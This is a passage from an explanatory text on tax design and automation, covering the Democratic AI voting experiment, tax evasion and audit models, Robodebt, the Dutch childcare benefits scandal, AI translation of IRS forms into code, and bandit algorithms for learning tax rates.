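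In *Who Should Get Money?*, Capozza and Srinivasan (2024) had a sample of the general population make decisions about pairs of recipients with different real incomes. They found that Americans' weights favour the poor more than the country's taxes and transfers do. This is further evidence against inferring the public's values from the tax code, although a choice about two recipients may not predict what someone thinks about a tax on millions of people.

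### Putting the rules to a vote

Voting produces a decision even when people disagree about fairness. In the simplest model, people vote on a flat tax that pays for an equal grant, and the voter with the median income decides. If she earns 70% of the average and the elasticity is 0.25, she wants a rate of 55%. The result is the same as giving her all the welfare weight.

With more complicated taxes, majority votes can also cycle. Suppose three people are dividing £90. A split of 45, 45 and 0 loses to one of 60, 0 and 30, because the first and third voters gain. That loses to 0, 40 and 50, which the second and third prefer. But the first two voters prefer the original split to that one. A program that adopted whatever a majority preferred to the current rule might therefore never stop changing the rule.

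Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a program to win votes. Most of the team worked at the AI company DeepMind. They used an investment game in which four players receive coins in each of ten rounds. One player always gets ten coins, and the other three get between two and ten each, depending on the group. Each player chooses how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players.

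Suppose the players receive 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins. The rich player contributes 5 and the others contribute everything, so the fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

| Rule | Rich player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the fraction of coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Koster and colleagues recorded thousands of people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. A second program then tried rules on these simulated players and adjusted the rules to win more votes. The team tested the result on real people, added the new data and repeated the process. The final rule mostly pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contribute, but gives almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half.

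In the main test, 2,508 people from Britain and the United States played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, and then voted on which to use for the final rounds. Smaller groups compared the learned rule with two other rivals.

| Rival | Vote for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction of coins contributed | 54.5% |
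| A rule learned from simulated players who only maximise their own winnings | 57.2% |
| People who had practised dividing the fund and earned £2 per vote | 63.3% |

The data on real players were important because the rule learned from purely self-interested players paid mainly the three poorer players whenever coins were unequal. Real players with ten coins then stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. When the poorer players received only two or four coins each, the rule learned from real players had no clear advantage over the rule based on the fraction contributed, winning 47.4% of the votes.

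The experiment shows that a program can find a popular way to divide a small fund, but it provides little evidence about income tax. Players received their coins at random, so nobody could claim to have earned them. They played for less than half an hour with at most £8 at stake, and could not leave the group or hide their coins. A real electorate would also have to vote on rules it had never tried.

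The votes also don't reveal anyone's welfare weights. Players knew whether they were rich or poor and could vote for whichever rule paid them more. Because a vote doesn't show how much a player cares, a rule can win by helping three people slightly and hurting the fourth badly. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest adding protection for minorities to the program's objective. Someone would then have to decide how much the minority's losses should count against the majority's votes. The researchers present their method as a way to develop policies, and want elected representatives to decide whether to adopt them.

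## From 2015: Automated assessment, audits and rate adjustment

After a legislature sets a tax schedule, a tax office has to find out what people earned and collect what they owe. Mirrlees assumed the office could observe earnings without error. In practice, people hide income, and tax offices increasingly use software to calculate bills, find evaders and sometimes adjust rates.

### Why most people don't hide their income

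Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published the standard model of tax evasion in 1972. As Sandmo's *An Evasive Topic* explains, the model treats hidden income as a risky investment. Suppose a person faces a flat tax at rate t and hides some of her income. If nobody notices, she saves t on each hidden pound. With probability p, the tax office finds the hidden income and charges a penalty rate φ on it instead. Her average gain per hidden pound is t − pφ, so she hides at least something whenever

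t > pφ.

Her dislike of risk affects only how much she hides. Suppose she earns £40,000, the tax rate is 30%, the penalty rate is 60% and her utility is the logarithm of what she has left. She hides nothing if the chance of detection is 50%, about £18,700 if it is 40%, and everything if it is below about 29%. Sandmo puts realistic audit rates well below 10%, so critics have objected that the model predicts far more cheating than there is.

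Sandmo offers several answers. People may overestimate the chance of an audit, or have a conscience that works like an extra tax on cheating. Many also have no opportunity to cheat. If an employer reports a worker's wages directly to the tax office, p is close to 1 for those wages, however rarely the office audits anyone.

A large experiment in Denmark supports the last explanation. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of over 40,000 taxpayers, and the tax office thoroughly audited a random half of them. The audits found almost no evasion of income that employers, banks and others had reported, which was about 95% of the total. People had hidden around 40% of the income that only they report. Overall, about 2% of income escaped tax. The next year, the office sent some people letters threatening an audit. The letters led them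 to declare more of their self-reported income, but had no effect on how much they declared of the income others had reported.

The most effective automation in tax collection is therefore very simple and needs no AI. A computer compares the wages on a tax return with the wages the employer reported. More sophisticated software is useful mainly for business income and other amounts that only the taxpayer reports.

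Enforcement also affects the best tax rates. Joel Slemrod and Wojciech Kopczuk argued in *The Optimal Elasticity of Taxable Income* (2002) that governments partly choose the elasticity, for example by deciding which kinds of income to tax. Suppose the Pareto parameter is 2 and the planner gives top earners no weight. With an elasticity of 0.25, the best top rate is 67%. If closing some deductions and making banks report more lowers the elasticity to 0.15, the best rate rises to 77%. A planner who assumes the first elasticity cannot change will set the rate too low, when they could have improved the tax base first.

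A tax office should stop hiring auditors before the revenue from one more only just pays for her. Suppose another auditor costs £60,000 and brings in £100,000 from people with a welfare weight of 0.5. The planner counts their payments as a loss of £50,000, so hiring her makes society £10,000 worse off. Keen and Slemrod (2016), in *Optimal Tax Administration*, summarise the benefit of enforcement with the enforcement elasticity of tax revenue, which plays the same role for enforcement as the elasticity of taxable income does for tax rates. If a tax office spends 1% of its revenue on enforcement and taxpayers' average weight is 0.5, it should expand only if 1% more enforcement would raise revenue by more than 0.02%. The hours that honest taxpayers spend looking for receipts raise that threshold further.

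### Writing tax law as a program

France's tax office calculates income tax with a program written in its own language, M, which dates from 1990. The office published the M code in 2016, but running it produced some wrong tax bills because the office had withheld another part of the program. Denis Merigoux, Raphaël Monat and Jonathan Protzenko worked out how the missing part behaved and wrote a modern replacement for the software that runs M. They checked it against the office's private test cases, and by 2021 the office had begun to adopt it.

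M is hard to compare with the law because it is structured differently. Statutes usually give a general rule in one place and exceptions in others, whereas programmers tend to merge them into a single calculation. If parliament changes one exception, somebody has to find every line it affects. Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Protzenko designed a language called Catala to avoid this. A Catala program keeps each rule next to the legal text it comes from and marks exceptions as exceptions. If two exceptions apply and the law doesn't rank them, the program stops and reports a conflict. They tested Catala on French family benefits and found a mistake in the government's calculator.

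People still have to write the Catala code, which is slow work. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, had AI models do the translation for the forms of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax office. They used the forms and their instructions instead of the statutes, because forms are more concrete. Their system works as follows:

1. It turns each box on a form into an empty function, to be filled with the calculation for that box.
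2. An AI model reads the instructions and writes the functions.
3. The program calculates a set of sample returns for which the correct value of every box is known.
4. Where a box is wrong, the model rewrites the function for that box, and the program runs again.

When the boxes match, the researchers freeze the program and test it on new returns written by accountants. They compare this method with four simpler ones. In the first two, the model calculates the tax itself, with or without searching the web. In the third, it writes the program once, and in the fourth, it debugs the whole program without being told which box is wrong. The table gives the share of returns that were entirely correct.

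| Model | Calculates the tax itself | Also searches the web | Writes a program once | Debugs the whole program | Repairs box by box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 53% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 93% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 18% | 38% | 95% |

Writing and testing a program was much more accurate than asking a model for the answer. The new box-by-box repairs helped less. Han and colleagues tested seven models, and ordinary debugging did at least as well as these repairs for all of them except GPT-5.5.

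A perfect score on this test is also limited evidence of accuracy, because the sample is small. The researchers describe a test set of 51 returns, but the reported percentages are consistent with 40 returns for the programs and 50 for the direct calculations. If a program gets all 40 returns right, its true error rate could be as high as about 7%. Americans file around 150 million returns a year, so a 1% error rate would produce about 1.5 million wrong bills.

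Such code could also help a tax designer, because it reveals marginal rates that are hard to see in the law. One function in Han and colleagues' program calculates how much state and local tax people can deduct from their income. The limit is $40,000, but it falls by 30 cents for every dollar of income between $500,000 and $600,000. Someone in that range who deducts the full amount allowed therefore adds $1.30 to her taxable income when she earns another dollar. If she is in the 35% bracket, her marginal rate is 45.5%. A program could calculate T′(z) this way for every household, although tax advisers could use the same program to search for loopholes.

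The forms themselves may be wrong, since they contain only the tax office's reading of the law. Even a perfect translation of them would copy any mistake into every tax bill.

### Robodebt

Australia's government made a mistake of this kind in a system that the public came to call Robodebt. From 2015, its welfare department began to automate the search for people who had received too much in benefits. The department had people's annual incomes from the tax office, but benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, so the program divided each annual income by 26 and compared the result with what the person had declared. If people couldn't explain the difference with payslips, sometimes from years earlier, the program used the average to calculate a debt.

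Suppose the benefit is $550 a fortnight. A claimant can earn $150 a fortnight without losing any of it, and loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the second half.

| | Her actual earnings | Correct benefit | Earnings after averaging | Benefit after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
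| First 13 fortnights | $2,000 | no claim | $1,000 | no claim |
| Last 13 fortnights | $0 | $550 | $1,000 | $125 |

She has received $7,150 and is entitled to all of it. The program calculates that she should have received $125 a fortnight and charges her $5,525.

Averaging can also go wrong for people who claim all year. If someone earns nothing in one fortnight and $2,000 in the next, the correct benefits are $550 and zero, or $275 on average. Averaging treats them as earning $1,000 each fortnight, which gives only $125. The error can favour the claimant too. Someone who alternates between nothing and $300 should get $512.50 on average, but would get $550 if their income were averaged to $150. The calculation is reliable only for people with steady earnings, who are less likely to need unemployment benefits.

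From 2017, members of a tribunal ruled that averages alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept using averages. In November 2019, the government conceded in court that such a debt was unlawful, and a federal judge later found that the government had wrongly demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023.

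The department applied the wrong rule with correct arithmetic, so a better model would not have helped. It had also shifted the burden of proof to claimants. Previously, staff had usually investigated a discrepancy before claiming the money, for instance by asking the employer. Under Robodebt, claimants had to prove that the calculated debt was wrong, and anyone who gave up and paid looked like a success in the department's figures.

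### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office also pays childcare benefits. Parents have to pay part of the cost themselves, and for years the office held that anyone who failed to prove they had paid their full share was entitled to nothing. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not document €500 of her own payments might have to return all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

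From 2013, the office used an algorithm to help decide whom to check. It scored applications for risk, based on earlier applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Applications with high scores went to an official, who got no explanation of the score. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the government has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims.

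Officials reviewed the flagged cases, as Robodebt's critics had wanted in Australia, but their review did very little to protect parents. The officials didn't know why a case was suspicious, and the all-or-nothing rule left them little room for leniency if a form was incomplete. Most of the financial damage came from that rule, which people had written and judges had upheld, while the algorithm made the harm fall more heavily on foreigners.

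### Choosing whom to audit

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it does not record taxpayers' race. They used 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly from 2014. The result is a range because they estimated race from names and neighbourhoods, which is an imperfect method. The risk of an audit was low even for Black taxpayers, since only 0.54% of all taxpayers were audited.

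Much of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers comes from people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, the subsidy for low-paid workers. The IRS audits claimants more often than most other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. But even among claimants, Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely as others to be audited, including when Elzayn and colleagues compared people who had underpaid by similar amounts.

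The main cause was that the IRS's primary program for auditing claimants looked for excess credits rather than all unpaid tax. Suppose one claimant wrongly lists a child who lives elsewhere and receives $3,000 too much in credits. Another hides most of her business income, which gets her $2,000 in excess credits and saves her $8,000 in other taxes. The IRS's program would pick the first claimant, whereas a program that looked for all unpaid tax would pick the second. Black claimants appeared more likely to break the rules about children, and the claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black.

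Elzayn and colleagues tested this explanation with nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, which show how much people underpay whether or not they look suspicious. They simulated a program that maximised the total unpaid tax it found. It audited Black claimants less often than others and recovered more money from the same number of claimants. A planner with welfare weights would have another reason to prefer such a program, since someone with a hidden business is richer than she appears.

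But the IRS had a practical reason for its choice, since it can ask for a child's school records by post, whereas checking a business takes a skilled auditor much longer. The comparison holds the number of audits fixed but not their cost, so an office with a small budget might not be able to follow the simulated program. The choice of objective also doesn't explain the whole gap. Black claimants faced more audits than their excess credits alone would predict, perhaps because the data on who looks after a child are less accurate for Black families. The IRS keeps its actual model secret so that taxpayers can't manipulate it, which limits what Elzayn and colleagues could publish.

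Random audits are useful, but most of them burden honest people. The IRS carries out about 15,000 a year to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay, and uses the results to train one of its models for choosing other audits. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, asked whether one set of audits could both raise money and estimate the gap. They treated the task as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm has to balance earning as much as possible now against learning how to earn more later.

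Always auditing the most suspicious returns makes the estimate far too high. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 returns look risky and hide £1,000 each, while the other 900 hide £100 each. The true gap is £190,000. If the tax office audits 20 risky returns and nine others, it will find an average of about £721 per return, and multiplying that by 1,000 gives an estimate of about £721,000. To correct this, the office can weight each audited return by the inverse of its chance of being audited. Each risky return counts five times because the office audited a fifth of them, and each of the others counts 100 times because it audited one in a hundred. The estimate is then 20 × 5 × £1,000 + 9 × 100 × £100, which is £190,000.

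Henderson and colleagues' method groups returns by predicted risk, selects more of the riskier groups for audit, and applies this correction. They tested it on the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014, with 500 pieces of information about each return. It found about as much unpaid tax as other methods, and its estimate of the tax gap was right on average, though less precise. Choosing only the returns with the highest predictions also raised a lot of money, but it badly biased the estimate. Auditing even a few people at random greatly reduced that bias. The methods that raised the most money also selected more high earners and fewer people who turned out to owe nothing.

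### What tax offices use AI for in 2026

The IRS had 126 uses for AI in June 2025, up from ten in 2022, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Forty-three were for finding fraud or unpaid tax, and 18 of those were in operation. The software usually gives each case a score or recommends an audit, and an official decides whether to go ahead. Another 13 were chatbots and phone bots, which handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season.

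The IRS has had trouble checking how well these tools work. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the Treasury's tax inspector general found the agency's chatbot data too unreliable to show whether the chatbots help. Incorrect answers could lead people to file incorrect returns, according to *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* (Cohn, 2026). The inspector general also found that many audits chosen by the IRS's models ended with no change in the tax, according to the blog Don't Mess With Taxes. A further report in September 2026 found hundreds of AI uses at the agency, some of which it had not yet assessed for risk (described in Cohn's *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*), although IRS policy calls for independent reviews of all high-impact uses.

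The IRS cut more than a quarter of its staff in 2025, and its chief now wants an "AI-first IRS" to get more out of the remaining staff, according to Heckman (2026), in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*. GAO found limits to how far software can replace auditors. One official said that the IRS might not use a new model for choosing audits because it no longer had the staff to carry them out. Fewer audits also produce less data on who underpays, so the models will get worse as the agency relies on them more.

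India's tax authorities are trying to rely less on what any one taxpayer reports. *Tax department turns to AI for sharper scrutiny, compliance* (Mondal, 2026) describes how they increasingly compare income tax returns with sales tax returns, electronic invoices and records of goods in transit. If one firm claims a refund for tax on its purchases and the supplier never paid that tax, the software can flag the pair. This extends third-party reporting to business income, where the Danish experiment found most of the cheating. The comparison is weaker if both firms are part of the same fraud, so the authorities also look for chains of fake companies.

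### Rates that adjust themselves

Some tax rules change the amounts people owe without a new vote. The most common is indexation, which raises tax thresholds in line with prices. Under the earlier schedule with a £10,000 allowance and a 20% rate, someone earning £20,000 pays £2,000, or 10% of her income. If prices and wages both rise by 10%, she earns £22,000 and her pay buys no more than before, but her tax rises to £2,400, or 10.9%. Raising the allowance to £11,000 brings her average tax rate back to 10%.

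The United States has indexed its income tax brackets to inflation since 1985. British law also raises the main tax-free allowance with prices by default, but parliament has overridden this and frozen the allowance at £12,570 since 2021. The freeze raises a lot of money without changing the rates. An automatic rule doesn't prevent such a tax increase, but it can make it more visible because ministers have to propose suspending the rule.

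Switzerland has gone further with its levy on carbon dioxide from heating fuels, which began in 2008 at 12 francs a tonne. The government set a series of emissions targets and decided in advance how much the levy would rise if emissions exceeded them. For example, the levy would rise to 96 francs in 2018 if emissions in 2016 were above 73% of their 1990 level, and to 120 francs if they were above 76%. Emissions were between the two, so the levy rose to 96 francs. Emissions also exceeded the next target, and since 2022 the levy has been 120 francs, or about 32 centimes on a litre of heating oil.

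This rule avoids some of the trouble that Kydland and Prescott found with a planner who keeps recalculating the best policy. A household choosing a new boiler can look up when the levy might rise and by how much. Officials do not have to estimate how people will respond, because the levy keeps rising until they respond enough. But 120 francs may not be the best rate, because a tax on pollution should match the harm that another tonne does, and a missed target is poor evidence of how large that harm is.

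The law also capped the levy at 120 francs. In 2021, Swiss voters rejected a new law that would have raised the cap to 210, so the levy could not rise above 120 even though emissions had missed the target.

### Who may set a tax?

Switzerland's constitution requires the law to settle the main features of every tax, including who pays and how to calculate the amount. The government can adjust the levy within limits parliament has set. Courts in the United States have recently had to decide how much of its taxing power Congress can delegate.

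In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a charge on telephone companies that pays for services in rural areas, schools and libraries. The law does not specify the rate, so the Federal Communications Commission sets it every quarter, using figures from a private company. By 2025 the rate was more than a third of the firms' revenue from interstate and international calls. The challengers argued that Congress must at least set a maximum. The court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that Congress had limited the rate in both directions by saying what the money was for and that it should be "sufficient". The court also found the private company's role lawful, because the company only advised and the commission made the decision.

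In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), by contrast, the court ruled against the government, again by six votes to three. The president had imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency law that lets him "regulate" imports, and the court held that this does not include the power to tax them. Congress can let someone else calculate a tax, but it must first give them the power to tax.

These rulings suggest that an American agency could use an algorithm to set a rate, as long as a statute authorises the tax and states its purpose, and officials can reject the result. A program that calculates how much money rural telephone services need would be in much the same position as the private company. It is less clear that Congress could tell an agency to choose whichever income tax maximises social welfare. With a Pareto parameter of 2 and an elasticity of 0.25, the best top rate ranges from zero to 67%,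 depending on the welfare weight given to top earners. If the statute did not specify that weight, a court might well find that Congress had given no real guidance.

European law puts more limits on decisions about individuals. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal effects. A country can make exceptions by law if it provides safeguards. Germany, for example, allows fully automatic tax assessments but sends some returns to an official. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning might apply to a tax office whose staff nearly always follow a risk score, though an audit less clearly has legal effects than a refused loan does.

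The EU's AI Act of 2024 places fairly light requirements on tax offices. It sets strict requirements for AI that the police use to investigate crimes, but according to its preamble, these do not extend to systems that tax and customs authorities use for ordinary administrative work. AI that decides who qualifies for essential public benefits does face strict requirements, so the Act would probably have covered the Dutch childcare model, but it might not cover a similar model for choosing income tax audits in the same way. The Act also excludes simple programs that only follow rules written by people, so it would not have covered Robodebt's averaging, although Article 22 could still have applied.

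The GDPR and the EU's AI Act do little to regulate an algorithm that sets tax rates for a whole country. Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from automated decisions made about them individually, and the AI Act does not list choosing a tax schedule as a high-risk use.

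## 2018 to 2025: Algorithms that learn tax rates by experiment

Economists usually estimate an elasticity from past data, put it into a formula like Saez's and recommend the resulting rate. A planner could instead keep trying different rates to find out how people respond, as websites do with prices and advertisements. Some of the harm from these experiments falls on the people who face the bad rates.

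### Setting a rate when the elasticity is uncertain

The formula can mislead even when the data come from a good experiment. *Optimal taxation and insurance using machine learning* (Kasy, 2018) shows this for health insurance, which raises the same problem as a tax because the planner weighs people's money against public money and people respond to the rate. The paper uses data from the RAND experiment, which from 1974 to 1981 randomly assigned American families to insurance plans that left them paying different shares of their medical bills.

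| Share of the bill the patient pays | Average spending on care |
|---|---|
| 95% | $1,639 |
| 50% | $1,634 |
| 25% | $1,580 |
| 0% | $2,174 |

Suppose a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to a sick person as to the insurer, and spending responds to the patient's share of the bill with a constant elasticity η. The insurer should then cover 1/(1 + η/0.5) of the bill. One published estimate of η is about 0.5, and at that value patients should pay half.

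But the elasticity isn't constant, since spending barely changes until care is nearly free. Kasy fitted a smooth curve to the data with Gaussian process regression, a machine-learning method that assumes similar rates produce similar behaviour. Expected welfare was highest when patients paid 18%. By the same estimates, charging them 50% would lower welfare by $98 per person. The 95% confidence range for the best rate runs from free care to 32%. None of the plans Kasy used charged between 0% and 25%, so the method had to interpolate the curve around 18%.

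If the elasticity can't be estimated precisely from the data, a planner can choose a rate that does well on average over the plausible values. Suppose a country has a flat tax of 30% and wants to raise as much revenue as possible. The elasticity is 0.1 with a probability of 70% and 1.1 with a probability of 30%, so its average is 0.4. Putting the average into the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.4), or 71%, but expected revenue is highest at about 84%. This is because if the elasticity is 1.1, high taxes have already shrunk incomes so much that a further increase loses little revenue, while if it is 0.1, most of the income is still there to tax.

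Lockwood, Sial and Weinzierl (2020), in *Designing, not Checking, for Policy Robustness*, applied this reasoning to the American income tax. They asked nine public finance economists how likely various long-run elasticities were. Allowing for the uncertainty raised the best marginal rates on incomes above $100,000 by about seven percentage points, or five if the government has to balance its budget whatever the elasticity is. The welfare gain was 0.7% of consumption in the first case and 0.2% in the second. Nine economists are a small sample, and they may share the same mistakes.

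A more cautious planner might prepare for the worst case. Vairo (2025), in *Robustly Optimal Income Taxation*, assumes that the planner doesn't know all the ways people could earn money, including risky ones. The planner can then get the best worst-case result with a schedule whose marginal rates never fall as income rises. Under falling rates, someone who swaps a steady £50,000 for an even chance of £20,000 or £80,000 pays less tax on average, so the tax system rewards taking the risk. But Vairo also cites work by Anmol Bhandari and co-authors in which uncertainty about the distribution of productivity can make the best schedule less progressive.

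### A planner who sees only yes or no

All these planners take their uncertainty as given. A planner that can change the tax rate could reduce that uncertainty, but it has to decide how often to try a new rate (exploration) and how often to use the one that looks best so far (exploitation). Bandit algorithms make this choice automatically. Their name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, because a gambler with several machines can learn which pays best only by playing them.

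The gambler sees each payout, but a planner can't see anyone's well-being. If the planner told a bandit algorithm to maximise something observable, such as employment, the algorithm might cut unemployment benefits until the unemployed were as miserable as possible. *Adaptive Maximization of Social Welfare* (Cesa-Bianchi, Colomboni and Kasy, 2024; published in *Econometrica* in 2025) uses this example to explain why taxation needs a different algorithm.

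In the basic model, T people arrive one at a time, and each decides whether to buy a good that the planner taxes. Person i would pay up to vᵢ on top of the normal price, so she buys if the tax x is no higher than vᵢ. The planner sees only whether she buys. If she does, the government gets x and she gains vᵢ − x, which the planner multiplies by a welfare weight λ between 0 and 1.

Let G(x) be the share of people who accept at tax x. Average welfare is then

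U(x) = x G(x) + λ × (area under G above x).

The area measures what buyers gain. Someone who would pay up to £2.50 in tax counts towards demand at every tax up to £2.50, so at a tax of £1 she adds £1.50 to the area, which is her gain.

Suppose a port taxes ferry tickets. Passengers' willingness to pay on top of the fare is spread evenly from £0 to £3, and λ is 0.5.

| Tax | Share who buy | Revenue per person | Benefit to passengers | Welfare |
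|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 100% | £0 | £1.50 | £0.75 |
| £1 | 67% | £0.67 | £0.67 | £1.00 |
| £1.50 | 50% | £0.75 | £0.38 | £0.94 |
| £2 | 33% | £0.67 | £0.17 | £0.75 |

The best tax is £1, a third of the most anyone would pay. A monopolist, who gives passengers' benefit no weight, would charge half of that maximum, or £1.50. With evenly spread demand, the best tax is (1 − λ)/(2 − λ) of the maximum, where λ is the weight on passengers' benefit.

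### Why it has to try bad rates

The monopolist can compare a tax of £1 with one of £2 just by trying both and seeing which raises more. The planner also needs the area under the demand curve between them, which depends on how many people would buy at £1.20 or £1.70. It may have to try those taxes even if they are already known to be poor choices.

Suppose that, of every 1,000 passengers, 548 would pay up to £1 and 412 up to £4. The planner doesn't know whether the other 40 would pay up to £2 or up to £3.

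| Tax | Passengers who buy | Welfare if the 40 would pay £2 | Welfare if the 40 would pay £3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 1,000 | £1,638 | £1,658 |
| £2 | 452 | £1,316 | £1,336 |
| £3 | 412 or 452 | £1,442 | £1,562 |
| £4 | 412 | £1,648 | £1,648 |

The best tax is £4 in one case and £1 in the other. But the planner could charge £1 and £4 forever without finding out which case it is in, because the number of people who buy at each of those taxes is the same in both cases. To find out, it has to try a tax above £2 and no higher than £3. A tax of £3 reduces welfare by at least £96 per 1,000 passengers, while choosing wrongly between £1 and £4 reduces it by only £10.

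Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues used a similar example to prove a limit on how quickly any algorithm can learn. Their measure is regret, the welfare lost compared with using the best fixed tax from the start. Suppose two candidate taxes differ in welfare by ε per person, on a scale where 1 is the most anyone would pay. The algorithm can tell which is better only from a small difference in demand. Detecting that difference takes about 1/ε² people, just as it takes many tosses to detect a slightly biased coin. Each of these people faces a bad tax, so learning loses about 1/ε² in welfare. An algorithm that never learns could lose ε for each of T people, or εT in total. Any algorithm must lose roughly the smaller of these two amounts, which is largest when they are equal. They are equal when ε is T^(−1/3), and regret is then about T^(2/3).

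An ordinary bandit algorithm learns by trying the candidates themselves, so each mistake adds only ε to regret, and learning adds about 1/ε in total. That total equals εT when ε is T^(−1/2), which makes regret about T^(1/2). For a million taxpayers, the two rates, T^(2/3) and T^(1/2), give regret of about 10,000 and 1,000, before constants. At the ferry port, where the scale runs to £3, that would be £30,000 and £3,000.

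The table compares taxation with two related problems, for a million people and again before constants.

| Problem | Choosing from a short list of rates | Choosing any rate |
|---|---|---|
| A monopolist sets a price to raise revenue | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| A planner sets a tax to maximise welfare | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| A broker sets a price to maximise the gains of a buyer and a seller | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

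The planner's disadvantage disappears when the monopolist can also choose any price, because searching a continuous range is slow anyway. The broker does worst because a tiny price change can stop a valuable trade, so it can't assume that nearby prices give similar results.

### An algorithm that explores more

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues modified a standard bandit algorithm called Exp3, whose name refers to exponential weights for exploration and exploitation. Their version works as follows:

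1. Divide the range of possible taxes into K equal steps.
2. For each new person, draw a tax at random. Most of the time, give each tax a chance proportional to exp(η × its estimated total welfare so far), where η now sets how strongly the algorithm favours the taxes that look best. With a small probability γ, pick any tax with equal chances.
3. If the person accepts, add 1 divided by the chance of drawing that tax to its estimated demand. If the chance was 0.5%, one acceptance counts as 200.
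4. Recalculate the welfare of every tax from estimated demand at that tax and at all higher ones, and return to step 2.

The third step uses the same correction as the tax office that audited some returns more often than others. Ordinary Exp3 can use a smaller γ because it doesn't require information about demand at taxes it will never use.

This algorithm's regret grows as T^(2/3), apart from a small logarithmic factor, and no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The guarantee holds even if passengers change over time, for example if demand falls in a recession. But regret is measured only against the best fixed tax, and a planner who adjusted the tax to the recession might do better than any fixed tax.

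The guarantee is also loose. For a million ferry passengers, the best tuning uses about 40 possible taxes and picks one at random for about 1% of people. Regret is then at most about £130,000, compared with £250,000 if every tax were drawn at random. The best tax would produce welfare of £1 million. The algorithm should usually do better than its worst case. In Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' simulation with evenly spread demand, average regret started at the level of random choice and fell by more than half.

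Learning is faster if welfare is concave, meaning that its graph never bends upwards. Welfare then has a single peak, and any tax between two candidates is at least as good as the worse of them, so testing it loses little welfare. For this case, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues designed a search that gradually narrows the range. At the port, it starts by testing £0.75, £1.50 and £2.25, along with taxes in between to estimate the area under the demand curve. Once the data show that £1.50 is better than £2.25, the search drops every tax above £2.25, because the peak can't be there. It next tests £0.75, about £1.13 and £1.50, and already has data on the first and last.

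Regret now grows only as T^(1/2), again apart from logarithmic factors. However, this requires a stable population and concave welfare, and the planner can't confirm concavity without trying many of the taxes the search is meant to skip. In the example with three kinds of passenger, the search could discard the best tax.

### From one rate to a schedule

For an income tax, the algorithm learns a separate rate for each bracket, and each bracket has its own welfare weight. In this version, each person has one possible wage and decides only whether to work. Regret grows with the cube root of the number of brackets, so it is roughly twice as large with ten brackets as with one.

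This is much easier than the problem Mirrlees studied, because nobody can do what Ada did and earn less to reach a lower bracket. *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (2026) suggests what happens when people have more options. It considers an employer learning how much to pay for each of m possible results of someone's work, and finds that regret over T workers grows as T^(m/(m+1)), apart from logarithmic factors. With ten possible results and a million workers, that is about 285,000. An income tax that lets people choose among ten income levels looks more like this problem than like ten separate ferries.

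Ramsey's taxes on goods are harder still, because ten goods with 21 possible rates each allow about 17 trillion combinations. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues sketch an algorithm for this case but leave the analysis of its regret for future work.

### Late responses, neighbours and bluffing

People may take decades to respond fully to an income tax. In the Danish study of job changes, the elasticity was about 0.2 in the short run and 0.5 in the long run. An algorithm that tested each rate for a year would measure the short-run elasticity and set taxes too high. It could also set them too low. Someone who is assigned a 20% rate this year and expects 40% next year will bring income forward, so the algorithm may greatly overestimate how much low taxes raise earnings. If each trial had to last ten years, the planner could run only four in 40 years. The algorithm could be trained on simulated taxpayers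 first, but their responses would only be as realistic as the simulation's assumptions.

Even when people respond immediately, their responses can vary too much for an algorithm to learn quickly. Kitagawa and Rowley (2024), in *Bandit Algorithms for Policy Learning*, tested a related algorithm in simulations based on an American job-training experiment. They assumed that everyone complied and that results arrived without delay, but the algorithm improved welfare only a little. They attribute this to large differences in how training affected different people.

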